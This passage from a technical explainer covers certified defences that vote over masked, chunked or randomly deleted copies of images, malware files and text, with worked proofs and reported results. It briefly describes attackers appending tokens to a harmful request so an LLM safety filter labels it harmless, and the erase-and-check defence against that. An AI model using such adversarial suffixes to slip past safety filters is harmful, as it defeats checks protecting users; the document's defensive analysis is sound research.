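Any substantial improvement therefore has to use something besides the vote share. Lee and colleagues measured how much room for improvement there might be, using random replacement on black-and-white digits. Each image has about 307,000 versions with one or two pixels flipped, few enough to check them all. For one pixel, the classifier was robust and correct on 95.4% of images, and the certificates covered 92.1%. For two pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The certificates missed many more robust images at two changes than at one because they had to hold even for base classifiers far worse than the real one.

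Knowing the structure of the base classifier can remove the gap. Lee and colleagues computed the exact worst case for decision trees that use each input feature at most once. Nobody has an equally efficient method for large neural networks.

Chen and colleagues also identify a limit that no proof can remove, because it comes from the masking. Suppose a message gives no sign of being harmful once a certain *K* words are hidden. Independent masking hides all of them in a fraction *q*^*K* of the copies, so "harmful" can win at most 1 − *q*^*K* of the vote. A majority certificate against even one substitution needs more than 1.5 − *q*. Comparing the two expressions shows that no value of *q* satisfies both unless *K* is at least five. If four words carry all the evidence, the defender cannot certify the message against a single changed word, however good the base classifier is. (The limit does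 not apply to a label that the base classifier gives by default when it sees no evidence.)

A defender can avoid this by not using majority voting. Chen and colleagues' detectors flagged a request if as few as one copy in about 20,000 looked harmful, which let them certify changes to about two tokens on average with the best model. This protects only the label "harmful" and risks flagging harmless requests, so they checked the threshold against ordinary prompts when setting it. When they raised the threshold to 10% of the copies, the average certified radius fell to zero.

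Masking important words less often would preserve more of the evidence. But the attacker can change which words look important, so the original and altered inputs would no longer have the same masking probabilities. The simple pairing of copies would then fail. Bojchevski and colleagues use separate rates for zeros and ones, a simple case that still allows a tight proof. Chen and colleagues consider the general problem open.

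## Splitting the input into contiguous chunks to cover localised attacks

Random masking is inefficient if the attacker can change only one contiguous patch of the input. Copies that keep scattered positions often include part of the patch, and one changed position is enough to make a copy's label unreliable. A copy that keeps a single contiguous chunk is more likely to miss the patch entirely. There are also far fewer possible chunks than sets of scattered positions, so the defender can classify every chunk instead of a random sample.

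### Blocks and bands in images

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, illustrate the difference with a grid of 8 × 8 pixels in which the attacker controls a 3 × 3 patch. If each copy keeps four pixels chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them lies in the patch is

1 − C(55, 4) / C(64, 4) ≈ 0.463.

Now suppose each copy keeps a 2 × 2 block, which also has four pixels. The block can start at any of the 64 pixels, wrapping round at the edges, and it overlaps the patch for 16 of those starting points. The overlap probability is 16/64, or 0.25.

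Both kinds of copy contain about 0.56 attacked pixels on average. But four scattered pixels hit or miss the patch almost independently, whereas the pixels in a block tend to hit or miss it together, so blocks concentrate the attacked pixels in fewer copies.

An *s* × *s* block overlaps an *m* × *m* patch from (*m* + *s* − 1)² starting points. Levine and Feizi also tried bands, which are full-height strips of *s* adjacent columns. Only *m* + *s* − 1 bands overlap the patch, but there are also fewer bands in total, one starting at each column of the image.

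The 8 × 8 grid has 635,376 sets of four pixels but only 64 blocks. A 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 blocks or 32 bands of any given size. The base classifier can label every one, so the defender can count the votes exactly. The certificate then holds with certainty instead of 95% confidence, and with bands it needs only 32 labels per picture, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for random sampling. This is why Levine and Feizi call the method "(de)randomized". Exact counting also makes it easy to use the runner-up's votes. On CIFAR-10, replacing sampled bands with all the bands raised the best certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

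The best setting on CIFAR-10 was a band four pixels wide. Against 5 × 5 patches, it reached 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy, compared with 13.3% certified and 68.3% clean for scattered removal. Each band keeps 128 pixels, and a patch touches eight of the 32 bands, or 25% of the copies. Scattered removal could keep only 25 pixels per copy, and about 46% of the copies still contained part of the patch. Its certificate covers changes to any 25 pixels, but the extra coverage doesn't help a defender who faces only patches.

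The chunk has to be contiguous for this to work. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 39.2% with two separate one-pixel-wide columns, compared with 53.2% with a single two-pixel-wide column.

Levine and Feizi also let the base classifier abstain on a strip. Many strips of a handwritten digit are entirely black, and a classifier forced to label one would vote arbitrarily. On MNIST, a threshold that let the base classifier give no label, or several, raised the best certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%. The threshold made little difference on CIFAR-10, where nearly every strip contains some information.

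For images, newer defences that hide a suspected region and keep the rest of the picture give better patch certificates than voting over small pieces. They certify a label if it stays the same under every pair of masks. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading defence of each kind on patches covering about 2% of the picture. The masking defence had a certified accuracy of 53.4% on ImageNet and 80.9% on CIFAR-10, against 41.2% and 68.6% for the voting defence.

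### Counting the chunks that a patch can touch

A file or a text has only one dimension, so blocks and bands both become chunks of consecutive elements. If the chunks overlap, with a chunk of *s* elements starting at every position, a patch of *p* elements touches *p* + *s* − 1 of them. Of these, *p* start inside the patch and *s* − 1 start at the positions just before it.

The ten-token message from earlier has ten chunks of three tokens if they wrap round at the end. A patch of two adjacent tokens touches four of them, so a unanimous vote becomes 6 to 4 at worst and the label stands. With three scattered tokens per copy, no message could be certified against two changes. Certification is possible with chunks only because the two changed tokens are neighbours. Two changes far apart would touch six chunks, enough to overturn the vote.

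Overlapping chunks are impractical for a program of a million bytes, because the base classifier would have to label a million of them. Malware detectors therefore cut the file into separate chunks of *z* bytes. In the worst case, the patch starts on the last byte of a chunk. Its other *p* − 1 bytes then extend into at most ⌈(*p* − 1)/*z*⌉ further chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so the patch touches at most

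*t* = ⌈(*p* − 1)/*z*⌉ + 1

chunks. Saha and colleagues and Gibert and colleagues both use ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1, which is sometimes one too many. A single changed byte lies in one chunk, for example, but their formula allows for two. This does no harm beyond making some certificates slightly smaller than they could be.

As with masking, each vote that switches from the winning class to a rival reduces the lead by two. The winning class therefore needs a lead of at least 2*t* votes if ties are resolved in its favour, and at least 2*t* + 1 if they are not.

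A program of 1,000,000 bytes splits into 1,954 chunks of 512 bytes, the last of which has only 64. A patch of 10,000 bytes touches at most 21 chunks, and each changed vote can cut the winner's lead by two, so the worst attack turns a lead of 998 to 956 into a tie at 977. Both malware defences resolve ties as "harmful", so 998 votes are enough to guarantee that label, while "harmless" needs 999, which is about 51% of the vote in either case.

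Independent random masking works poorly against a patch of this size. A copy hides all 10,000 bytes with probability *q*^10,000, which must exceed one half to certify even a unanimous vote. Each copy could then keep only about 69 of the million bytes on average, or about one byte to certify a label with 51% of the vote. Chunk voting lets the base classifier read 512 consecutive bytes.

Using separate chunks instead of overlapping ones barely weakens the bound, since the patch touches 1.07% of the separate chunks and would touch 1.05% of the overlapping ones. Separate chunks cover each byte exactly once, so the base classifier processes roughly as much data as an undefended detector would.

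For several patches, the defender adds up the chunks each can touch. The ten 100-byte patches from the earlier example therefore require a lead of 40, almost as much as one patch of 10,000 bytes.

The same reasoning applies to scattered substitutions, because *r* changed bytes touch at most *r* chunks. Against 137 substitutions, the median radius that Huang and colleagues certified with random deletion, the million-byte program would need 1,114 votes, or 57.0%. Random masking that keeps 512 bytes per copy would need 56.8%. At this attack size, contiguous chunks therefore require almost the same share of votes as random masking even when the changes are scattered, and the choice depends more on which kind of copy the base classifier can label accurately.

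### Chunk voting for malware

Chunk voting works only if the base classifier can recognise a harmful program from most of its chunks, including those that hold icons, text or ordinary library code. If only 100 of a harmful program's 1,954 chunks show any sign of harm, and the base classifier calls the rest harmless, the vote will label the program harmless even without an attack.

Saha and colleagues divided inputs of 2 MB into between four and 24 chunks, which they call windows. They used MalConv as the base classifier, and their published code trains a separate model for each position in the file. Undefended, MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.6%. The results on their test set were:

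| Chunks | Chunk size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, patch of up to one chunk | Certified accuracy, 200 KB patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 256 KB | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.2% | 52.7% | 47.1% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

Saha and colleagues emphasise certified accuracy against a patch that touches two chunks. This accuracy rises steadily with the number of chunks, but the patch also shrinks, from 512 KB to 85 KB. For a fixed patch of 200 KB, certified accuracy improves unevenly. They report it as 37% to 64% in the text, but as 12% to 47% in their detailed test results.

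The figure for four chunks is low because a patch that touches two of them can turn a unanimous vote into a tie. Ties count as harmful, so a harmful file can be certified only if the vote is unanimous, and a harmless file can never be certified.

The reason 24 chunks do not do better is less obvious. The detector labelled 90.2% of files correctly but certified only 54.0% against the smallest patch, so many of those correct labels must have won by only a few votes. Padding is a likely cause. A 500 KB program fills about six of the 24 chunks, and the other 18 contain only zeros. Those 18 votes are the same for every program of that length. If they split evenly, the six informative chunks decide the result, and the winning label can lead by at most six votes. If they favour one label by more than six, every program of that length gets that label. Letting the base classifier abstain on empty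 chunks, as Levine and Feizi did with black strips, might therefore help considerably.

Gibert and colleagues used much smaller chunks, of 512 to 4,096 bytes, and did not pad every file to a common length. A single model labels all the chunks, wherever they come from in the file. They tested three neural networks on programs of up to 1 MB. With MalConv, clean accuracy was about 96% for both the smallest and the largest chunks, and certified accuracy against one patch was as follows:

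| Patch size, as a share of the file | 512-byte chunks | 4,096-byte chunks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 49.1% |
| 45% | 40.3% | 25.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

The other two networks gave similar results. Across all networks and chunk sizes, certified accuracy was between 89% and 94% for a 10% patch and between 42% and 66% for a 40% patch. A harmful file can be certified against a 40% patch only if around 90% of its chunks vote "harmful", so accuracy this high suggests that signs of malware were spread widely through the test files. No file can be certified against a patch of half its length, since the patch can touch half the chunks plus one.

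Short programs explain much of the difference between the two chunk sizes. With 4,096-byte chunks, a program of 10,000 bytes has only three votes. Gibert and colleagues assume that any patch touches at least two chunks, so the winning class needs a lead of four votes. No program of 12,288 bytes or less can reach that lead. With 512-byte chunks, the limit falls to 1,536 bytes.

Saha and colleagues measured patches in bytes, while Gibert and colleagues measured them as a share of each file, so the two tables don't show that Gibert and colleagues' detector is twice as robust. A 200 KB patch is 10% of a 2 MB input but two thirds of a 300 KB program, and Gibert and colleagues' method cannot certify anything against a patch that covers two thirds of a file. The two groups also used different collections of programs and different limits on file size.

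The certified figures from Gibert and colleagues and from Saha and colleagues may not cover the same kinds of file. In one of Gibert and colleagues' set-ups, certified accuracy against small insertions was 95.1%, higher than the 93.3% clean accuracy on the whole test set. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same files, so their certified figures probably cover only malicious programs, which is also how they describe their certification procedure. Saha and colleagues' figures include harmless programs, which are harder to certify because a tied vote goes to the malicious class.

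### When the attacker adds content

Saha and colleagues pad every input to 2 MB with zeros, which lets their patch certificate cover attacks that append bytes to a program. If an attacker appends 10 KB to a 500 KB program, the new bytes replace zeros that the detector would have added anyway. The padded input keeps its length, and the original bytes stay in the same positions.

Without padding to a fixed length, appended bytes create new chunks. A new chunk can give the runner-up one extra vote, which reduces the lead by one, whereas an existing chunk that changes sides reduces it by two. Appending should therefore be easier to certify against than overwriting. For *p* appended bytes, Gibert and colleagues require a lead of

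⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1.

The stated lead can be one vote too few. If the original file ends partway through a chunk, the first appended byte may alter that chunk and reduce the lead by two. The other *p* − 1 bytes can create up to ⌈(*p* − 1)/*z*⌉ new chunks, each reducing the lead by one. The safe requirement is therefore ⌈(*p* − 1)/*z*⌉ + 2, which is one more than the stated lead unless *p* − 1 is a multiple of *z*.

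The problem arises, for example, with a 15-byte file split into three four-byte chunks and a final chunk of three bytes. Suppose that the final chunk and two others vote "harmful", the remaining one votes "harmless", and the attacker appends two bytes. The lead of two meets the stated requirement of ⌈2/4⌉ + 1 = 2, so the file gets a certificate. But the first new byte completes the fourth chunk, which can now switch to "harmless", and the second starts a fifth chunk, which can also vote "harmless". The vote would then go from 3–1 for "harmful" to 3–2 for "harmless".

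The proof makes an error when it converts chunks into votes. Gibert and colleagues correctly find that at most ⌈*p*/*z*⌉ + 1 chunks can be altered or new. They then adapt their proof for patches by halving the required lead. Halving would be right if all of these chunks were new, but one of them may be an existing chunk whose vote switches to another class.

The effect is small for long files. If an attacker appends 10,000 bytes to the million-byte program, the stated rule requires a lead of 21 votes and the safe rule requires 22. With an even number of chunks the lead is always even, so both rules require 988 votes. A single vote matters more for short programs divided into large chunks, and some published certificates for such programs may be invalid.

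To handle content inserted inside a program, Gibert and colleagues pad the headers and sections with zeros up to the chunk boundaries. A new section then adds only new chunks, and the stated lead is more than enough to cover them.

Padding does not help when the attacker extends an existing section. If the 15 bytes in the example are a section, the detector pads them to 16. After the attacker adds two bytes, the section has 17 bytes and the detector pads it to 20. The first added byte replaces the padding zero in the fourth chunk, so that chunk's vote can change and the result can again be 3–2 for "harmless". To cover this case, a defender should use the larger lead.

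The attacker must also leave the contents of each original section unchanged. Inserting content in the middle of a section shifts everything after it in that section, which can alter many of the original chunks. Adding or enlarging a section normally requires editing the program's headers too, and each altered header chunk can reduce the lead by another two votes. The defender can count these edits as extra patches, but the lead needed to withstand the inserted content alone does not account for them.

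Gibert and colleagues report that MalConv with 512-byte chunks had a certified accuracy of 94.9% against inserted content equal to 10% of the file, 85.6% at 50% and 43.1% at 90%. It fell to zero at 100%, when there can be as many new chunks as old ones. For patches, it reaches zero at half that size, because each chunk a patch touches can move a vote from the correct class to the wrong one, changing the margin by two.

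A detector can avoid alignment altogether by using measurements of the program instead of its bytes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* describes a detector that represents every program by 2,381 numbers, including byte frequencies and header properties. It puts related numbers into groups of about 50, sets a random 20% of the groups to zero, adds noise to some of the rest and votes over 50 such copies. Inserted bytes can't shift the list because its length is fixed. However, a changed group still appears in about 80% of copies, so the overlap count alone can't certify a change to even one group. A single insertion can also change byte frequencies, section sizes and header properties together, which makes it hard to translate a limit on changed numbers into a limit on changed bytes.

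### Erasing suspected additions from a prompt

Chunk voting suits long files because they have many chunks. A request to a chatbot may be only a few dozen words, and its meaning often depends on the whole sentence. For short inputs, removing the suspected addition and keeping everything else makes more sense, much as the newer image defences do.

Kumar and colleagues' *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced one such defence, erase-and-check. It protects a safety filter, a classifier that labels requests harmful or harmless, against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request so that the filter labels it harmless. The defence erases each stretch of tokens that the attacker might have added, one stretch at a time, and runs the filter on each shortened request and on the full one. If the filter labels any of them harmful, the defence rejects the request.

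If the attacker added a stretch of tokens no longer than the maximum erased length, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The defence therefore still rejects any harmful request that the filter recognises without the added tokens, whatever those tokens are, and the proof needs no vote. Erasing the addition also returns the original tokens to their positions, so alignment is not a problem.

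Kumar and colleagues consider three kinds of attack, and the number of checks rises steeply from one to the next. For a request of 100 tokens with up to 20 added at the end, there are only 20 possible endings to erase. If the added tokens can form a contiguous stretch anywhere in the request, there are 1,810 possible stretches. If the attacker can scatter them, there are 166,750 possible sets to erase for up to three added tokens, and more than 10²⁰ for up to 20. They name running time as the main limitation. The method is impractical for program files, since a million-byte program has almost ten billion stretches of up to 10,000 bytes.

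The other drawback is that the filter rejects more harmless requests as the maximum erased length grows, because a single false alarm among the shortened versions is enough to reject a request. Kumar and colleagues saw this especially with Llama 2 as the filter. The guarantee also does not cover an attacker who rewrites the original request, because erasing words cannot restore the ones the attacker replaced.

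Later defences check randomly altered copies of the input instead of searching exhaustively. Chen and colleagues' masking detectors can still reject a request on the basis of one suspicious copy. Unlike erase-and-check's guarantee, theirs also covers replaced words, but it holds only with high probability.

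## Certifying against insertions and deletions by deleting at random

The proof for masking compares copies position by position, so it fails when an attacker inserts even one element. If the attacker inserts the byte 00 in front of the earlier six-byte fragment 55 8B EC 83 EC 5C, no copy of the original can match a copy of the altered fragment, because masking preserves length and the copies have six and seven symbols. If the attacker also drops the final 5C, the lengths agree again, but all six positions differ and the copies match only when every position is masked. With a masking probability of 0.8, that happens 26% of the time, which is too little to certify even a unanimous vote.

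Deleting elements at random and closing the gaps solves the problem, because a copy of the seven-byte fragment that loses the 00 could equally have come from the original. With a deletion probability of 0.8, 80% of copies lose the 00, and these have the same distribution as copies of the original. A label that won 95% of the vote on the original therefore wins at least 80% of 95%, or 76%, on the seven-byte fragment.

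Huang and colleagues built *RS-Del* on this idea. The defence deletes each element independently with probability *p* and keeps the rest in order. Although it only deletes, its certificates cover insertions, deletions and substitutions. They call it a misconception that the defender's random changes must be the same kind as the attacker's. The proof only requires that inputs a few edits apart produce mostly the same copies, and inputs of different lengths can shrink to the same shorter sequence.

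### The proof on two short words

Suppose the input is the word STONE, and the attacker changes it to STRONG by inserting an R and replacing the E with a G. The deletion probability is 0.8, and the winning label has 95% of the vote over copies of STONE.

The proof begins with a longest common subsequence, which is the longest sequence that deletions alone can produce from both inputs. For STONE and STRONG, it is STON. A copy of STONE contains only letters from STON if it drops the E, which happens with probability 0.8. A copy of STRONG has to drop both the R and the G, which happens with probability 0.64.

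The four shared letters can be kept or dropped in 16 ways, each of which leaves the same remainder in both words if all the other letters are dropped. The probability of reducing STONE to TN, by dropping three letters and keeping two, is 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 2.0%. The probability of reducing STRONG to TN, by dropping four letters and keeping two, is 0.8⁴ × 0.2², or about 1.6%. The second probability is 0.8 times the first because STRONG has one more letter to drop. This ratio is the same for all 16 remainders, since it depends only on the difference in length. The base classifier gives a remainder the same label whichever word it came from.

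The 20% of STONE's copies that keep the E are unpaired. In the worst case, they all vote for the winning label, and the other 75 percentage points of its vote come from paired copies. Those copies are 0.8 times as common for STRONG, so they still give the label 60% of the vote. The label therefore keeps its majority even if every copy of STRONG that keeps the R or the G votes for something else.

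In general, let *μ* be the winning label's vote share, and suppose the attacker makes *i* insertions, *d* deletions and *s* substitutions. At most *d* + *s* elements of the original are then missing from the common subsequence, and the altered input is longer by *i* − *d*. The label keeps a share of at least

*p*^(*i* − *d*) · (*μ* − 1 + *p*^(*d* + *s*)).

Any common subsequence would give a valid bound, but the longest gives the best one.

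The defender doesn't know which edits to expect, so the last step is to find the worst mix of *r* edits. A substitution does the most damage because it both removes an original element and adds a foreign one. If all *r* edits are substitutions, the guaranteed share is *μ* − 1 + *p*^*r*. For two edits in the example, that is 59%, slightly below the 60% for STRONG. The defender minimises over the number of edits of each type, so they don't have to check the altered inputs themselves. Huang and colleagues calculate that more than 10³⁰⁸ files lie within 128 byte edits of any program.

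### Three formulas for the certified radius

A label keeps its majority as long as the guaranteed share is above one half. Solving for *r* gives the certified radius against insertions, deletions and substitutions together:

⌊log(1.5 − *μ*) / log *p*⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a program that wins 90% of the vote with a deletion probability of 0.995, log 0.6 / log 0.995 is 101.9, so the certificate covers any 101 edits.

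An attacker may be unable to make some kinds of edit. Three formulas cover all seven possible sets of permitted edits. The last column uses the same program as above.

| Edits that turn the certified input into the altered one | Guaranteed share after *r* edits | Certified radius | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − *μ*)/*p*^*r* | ⌊log(2 − 2*μ*) / log *p*⌋ | 321 |
| Insertions only, or insertions and deletions | *μ* · *p*^*r* | ⌊log(1/(2*μ*)) / log *p*⌋ | 117 |
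| Any set that includes substitutions | *μ* − 1 + *p*^*r* | ⌊log(1.5 − *μ*) / log *p*⌋ | 101 |

(The guaranteed shares hold for every *r* up to the certified radius.)

Deletions are the easiest to certify against, because every copy that random deletion can produce from the shortened input can also be produced from the original. If the base classifier gave all possible copies of the original the same label, that label would stay the same after any number of deletions.

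A certificate for a received file has to cover the reverse of the attacker's edits, so if the attacker could only insert, the formula for deletions applies, and the example file has a radius of 321 instead of 117. Huang and colleagues label the rows of their table by the edits that lead back to the certified input, so their insertion-only and deletion-only rows are swapped relative to those above.

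The defender can also change the share of the vote that a label needs. If a file counts as harmful when at least 5% of its copies look harmful, the 1.5 in the main formula becomes 1.05. With a deletion probability of 0.995, the largest possible radius for a harmful file rises from 138 bytes to 597. A harmless file then needs 95% of the vote, so its largest possible radius falls to 10. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this threshold raised the median radius for harmful files from 137 to 578 bytes and cut the median for harmless files from 137 to 10. They adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the detector missed about 7% of malware, as before. Lowering the threshold to 1% added only four bytes to the median for harmful files.

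### What a better proof might gain

Cohen and colleagues' certificate for added noise relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about optimal statistical tests. Applied to voting, the lemma identifies the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed vote share. That classifier assigns the winning label to the copies whose probability the attack reduces most, so the label loses as many votes as possible. To find the resulting share, the defender must rank all possible copies by how much the attack changes their probability. This is easy with masking, because the copies fall into only two groups.

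With deletion, the same copy can arise in several ways. In the six-byte fragment, the copy EC can come from either the third byte or the fifth, so its probability is twice that of either route alone. The altered fragment may have a different number of routes to the same copy. Counting the routes to one copy is manageable, but a defender would have to do it for every copy of every altered input within the radius. Huang and colleagues say in *AdaptDel* that these multiple routes make the usual ranking intractable. The common-subsequence proof avoids the ranking, but its bound can be too pessimistic.

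The proof's guarantee can be loose when symbols repeat. Suppose an input consists of five zeros and the attacker inserts a sixth. With a deletion probability of 0.8, the proof guarantees only that a label with 95% of the vote keeps at least 76% after the attack. But every copy of either input is a run of zeros, so the two inputs differ only in how often each length occurs. This makes the copies easy to rank, and the ranking shows that the label's share cannot fall below 91%.

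Programs contain many repeated bytes, so their certificates are probably smaller than they need to be. At a deletion probability of 0.995, the surviving bytes are on average 200 positions apart, so the original may be able to produce the same copy as the attacked file by keeping an equal byte near the one the attacker added. The proof still counts that copy as lost. Nobody has calculated how much this matters for real files. If all the symbols in an input are different and the attacker substitutes new ones, the original can't produce any copy that contains them, and no proof based on the vote share alone could do noticeably better.

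In *RS-Del*, Huang and colleagues suggest that their certificates are close to tight in practice, because they were larger than those from masking, whose bound is provably tight. This argument is weak because masking's bound is tight for masking, and a deletion classifier can get larger certificates simply because its top class receives a larger share of the vote. The comparison doesn't show how much larger the certificates could be with a better proof and the same votes.

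### Deletion and masking on program files

After *r* substitutions, a copy contains at least one changed element with probability 1 − *p*^*r*, whether the defender deletes elements or masks them independently. The formula itself therefore gives deletion no advantage over independent masking against substitutions alone. Huang and colleagues prove that, at equal vote shares, their bound is at least as good as the one for masking a fixed fraction of positions, but the advantage is tiny and comes from choosing positions independently rather than from closing the gaps left by deleted elements.

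Huang and colleagues trained MalConv to classify Windows programs from shortened copies and from masked ones, and compared the two methods at three removal rates, counting only substitutions as attacks. At each rate, deletion nevertheless had higher certified accuracy at every radius. Since the bounds are practically the same, the base classifier must have labelled shortened copies more reliably than masked ones.

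Huang and colleagues suggest that masked copies are harder to learn from. Most of each copy is the mask symbol, which dominated the training updates to the layer that turns bytes into lists of numbers. They capped the size of these updates, but training still converged more slowly than with deletion and ended with a larger error. At a removal rate of 95%, training took about 90 passes over the data with masking and 50 with deletion.

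MalConv's design may also have favoured deletion. The network detects patterns in stretches of 500 bytes. With 99.5% of a file masked, each stretch contains only two or three real bytes. With 99.5% deleted, each contains 500 real bytes, drawn from about 100,000 bytes of the program. Few machine instructions survive this intact, but the relative frequencies of the bytes do, and Huang and colleagues suggest them as one signal the detector may use. A network that handles widely spaced bytes better might narrow the gap between the two methods.

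Shorter copies are also faster to process. At a removal rate of 99%, one pass over the training data took 329 seconds with deletion and 1,788 with masking. For a one-megabyte file, MalConv labelled 1,000 shortened copies in 0.04 seconds and 1,000 masked copies in 0.35. Making the copies took much longer, 8.8 seconds with deletion and 15.6 with masking, because Huang and colleagues had not optimised that part of their code.

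### Text with more than two labels

With more than two labels, knowing the runner-up's share can enlarge a certificate, as it does for masking, and Huang and colleagues extended the proof in *CERT-ED* to use it. They add an upper limit on the runner-up's share, which assumes that every unpaired copy of the altered text votes for the runner-up. The certified radius then depends only on the winner's lead, *L*. Against all three kinds of edit it is

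⌊log(1 − *L*/2) / log *p*⌋.

The term inside the first logarithm becomes 1/(1 + *L*) if the altered text differs by insertions, with or without deletions, and 1 − *L* if it differs only by deletions. Suppose 80% of the copies of a news item are labelled "sport", 8% "business", and the rest one of two other topics. With 90% of the words deleted, the majority formula certifies three edits and the new formula certifies four.

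Huang and colleagues tested *CERT-ED* on five collections of English text, with the language model RoBERTa as the base classifier. For comparison, they trained the same model with Zeng and colleagues' random masking. They tried removal rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, and the table gives the rate they highlighted for each collection. The radii are medians, measured in words, and those for masking cover only substitutions.

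| Collection | Average words | Rate | Undefended accuracy | Masking: clean accuracy, radius | Deletion: clean accuracy, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| Spam-assassin (emails) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
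| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

Deletion matched or beat masking on the four collections of longer texts, while also certifying against insertions and deletions. The biggest difference was on film reviews at a 95% removal rate, where deletion reached 85.6% accuracy and masking fell to 50%, no better than guessing between "positive" and "negative". Huang and colleagues suggest that so many mask symbols may confuse the model.

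Masking did better than deletion on the short news items. At a 90% removal rate, masking had a clean accuracy of 92.4% and a median radius of four words, compared with 91.7% and three words for deletion. An average item has only about four words left at that rate. Masking preserves the item's length and the positions of those words, which Huang and colleagues think helps with short texts.

At a 90% deletion rate, the formula can certify at most six edits, so the medians for emails and unreliable news had reached the limit. Deleting 95% raised both medians to ten words. Accuracy did not fall on emails and fell by about two percentage points on unreliable news. Deletion was also faster than masking on every collection, taking 3.3 seconds rather than 13.3 to certify a film review.

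Few other methods certify text against added or missing words. Text-CRS claims to, but its certificates limit the total distance that words can move. If an attacker deletes the first of ten words, the other nine each move forward one place and the empty slot moves nine places to the end, for a total of 18. The largest certificate Text-CRS can issue for ten words allows a total of ten, so it does not cover this deletion. Huang and colleagues calculate that the edit-distance radius of Text-CRS is zero for any text longer than two words.

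Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid random copies. They limit how much one character edit can change the difference between two labels' scores, and divide the difference by that limit to get the certified radius. The network processes the text only once, and the guarantee is certain instead of highly probable. However, the method works only for convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than RoBERTa, and its certificates are small. On AG-News, its certified accuracy was 38.8% against one character edit and 13.9% against two. A single character edit changes at most two words, for example by splitting one with a space, so *CERT-ED*'s two-word certificates for at least half of these news items already cover it.

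### CERT-ED under attack

Huang and colleagues also ran five published attacks on 1,000 texts from each collection, with both defences removing 90% of the words. Three of the attacks swap or misspell words, and deletion did better than masking against these on every collection. On AG-News, for example, the word-swapping attack TextFooler cut accuracy to 22.1% for the undefended model, 48.5% with masking and 56.1% with deletion.

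The other two attacks, Clare and BAE-I, can also insert words, which only the deletion certificate covers. Yet masking did better than deletion in six of the ten comparisons. Against Clare on AG-News, masking kept 77.3% accuracy and deletion kept 67.9%. Overall, deletion did better in 19 of the 25 comparisons. Huang and colleagues report 20 in their text, but their table shows 19.

The time limit probably explains part of this. Each attack had ten minutes per text and counted as a failure if it ran out of time. Because deletion answers queries about three times faster than masking, the attacker could make more attempts against it. On AG-News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries against deletion and 4,253 against masking. On SatNews, every Clare attack on either defence ran out of time, so those results don't measure robustness. A limit on queries instead of minutes would have been fairer.

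Huang and colleagues avoided the timing problem in another test by attacking the undefended model and giving the successful altered texts to both defences. Deletion did better in 18 of 25 comparisons, including six of the ten with Clare and BAE-I. These attacks are weaker, though, because the attacker cannot adapt the text to the defence.

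## Training a classifier to read incomplete input

The proofs for masking, chunks and deletion hold for any base classifier, even one that guesses at random. Training affects only how many votes the correct label gets, but a prediction can't be certified without enough votes. For the handwritten digits with 45 of 784 pixels kept, a label needs 87.8% of the vote to be certified against eight changed pixels. The base classifier therefore has to recognise the digit in almost nine out of ten copies, each missing 94% of its pixels.

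An ordinary classifier can seldom read heavily ablated input because it was trained on complete inputs. The features it relies on, such as the outline of a digit or a familiar phrase, are mostly missing. It may also treat the removal as content, for example by processing blacked-out pixels as part of the picture. Its votes then scatter across labels, or nearly all go to one label regardless of the input.

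### The training loop

The remedy is to train the base classifier on the kind of copy it will have to label. The loop repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training inputs with their correct labels.
2. Draw a new random ablation at the removal rate planned for deployment, and apply it to the batch.
3. Have the classifier label the ablated copies, and compare its answers with the labels of the complete inputs.
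4. Adjust the classifier's parameters slightly to reduce the error.

An input loses different parts each time it comes up in training. Levine and Feizi removed the same pixels from every image in a batch to save time, then chose new pixels for the next batch.

Training the vote directly would be much harder because each training step would need many copies of every input. Vote counts also change in whole-number jumps, while standard training needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters.

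### Representing what is missing

Levine and Feizi give missing pixels a value that no real colour has. They store each grey pixel as two numbers, its brightness *s* and the inverse, 1 − *s*, so white is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and mid-grey is (0.5, 0.5). The two numbers add up to one for every real shade, while a missing pixel is (0, 0). A colour picture needs six channels instead of three, and the only change to the network is a wider first layer.

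Filling the gaps with the average pixel value of the training images worked almost as well. On MNIST, this simpler encoding lowered clean accuracy from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median certified radius from eight pixels to seven. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 78.3% to 77.7% and the median stayed at seven.

Bytes are simpler to mask, because a detector such as MalConv already looks up a list of numbers for each of the 256 byte values, and the designer can add another list for "masked". Language models already have a mask token. If elements are deleted instead of masked, the classifier must accept inputs of varying length and cannot tell where the gaps were.

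### Memorising pictures from a few pixels

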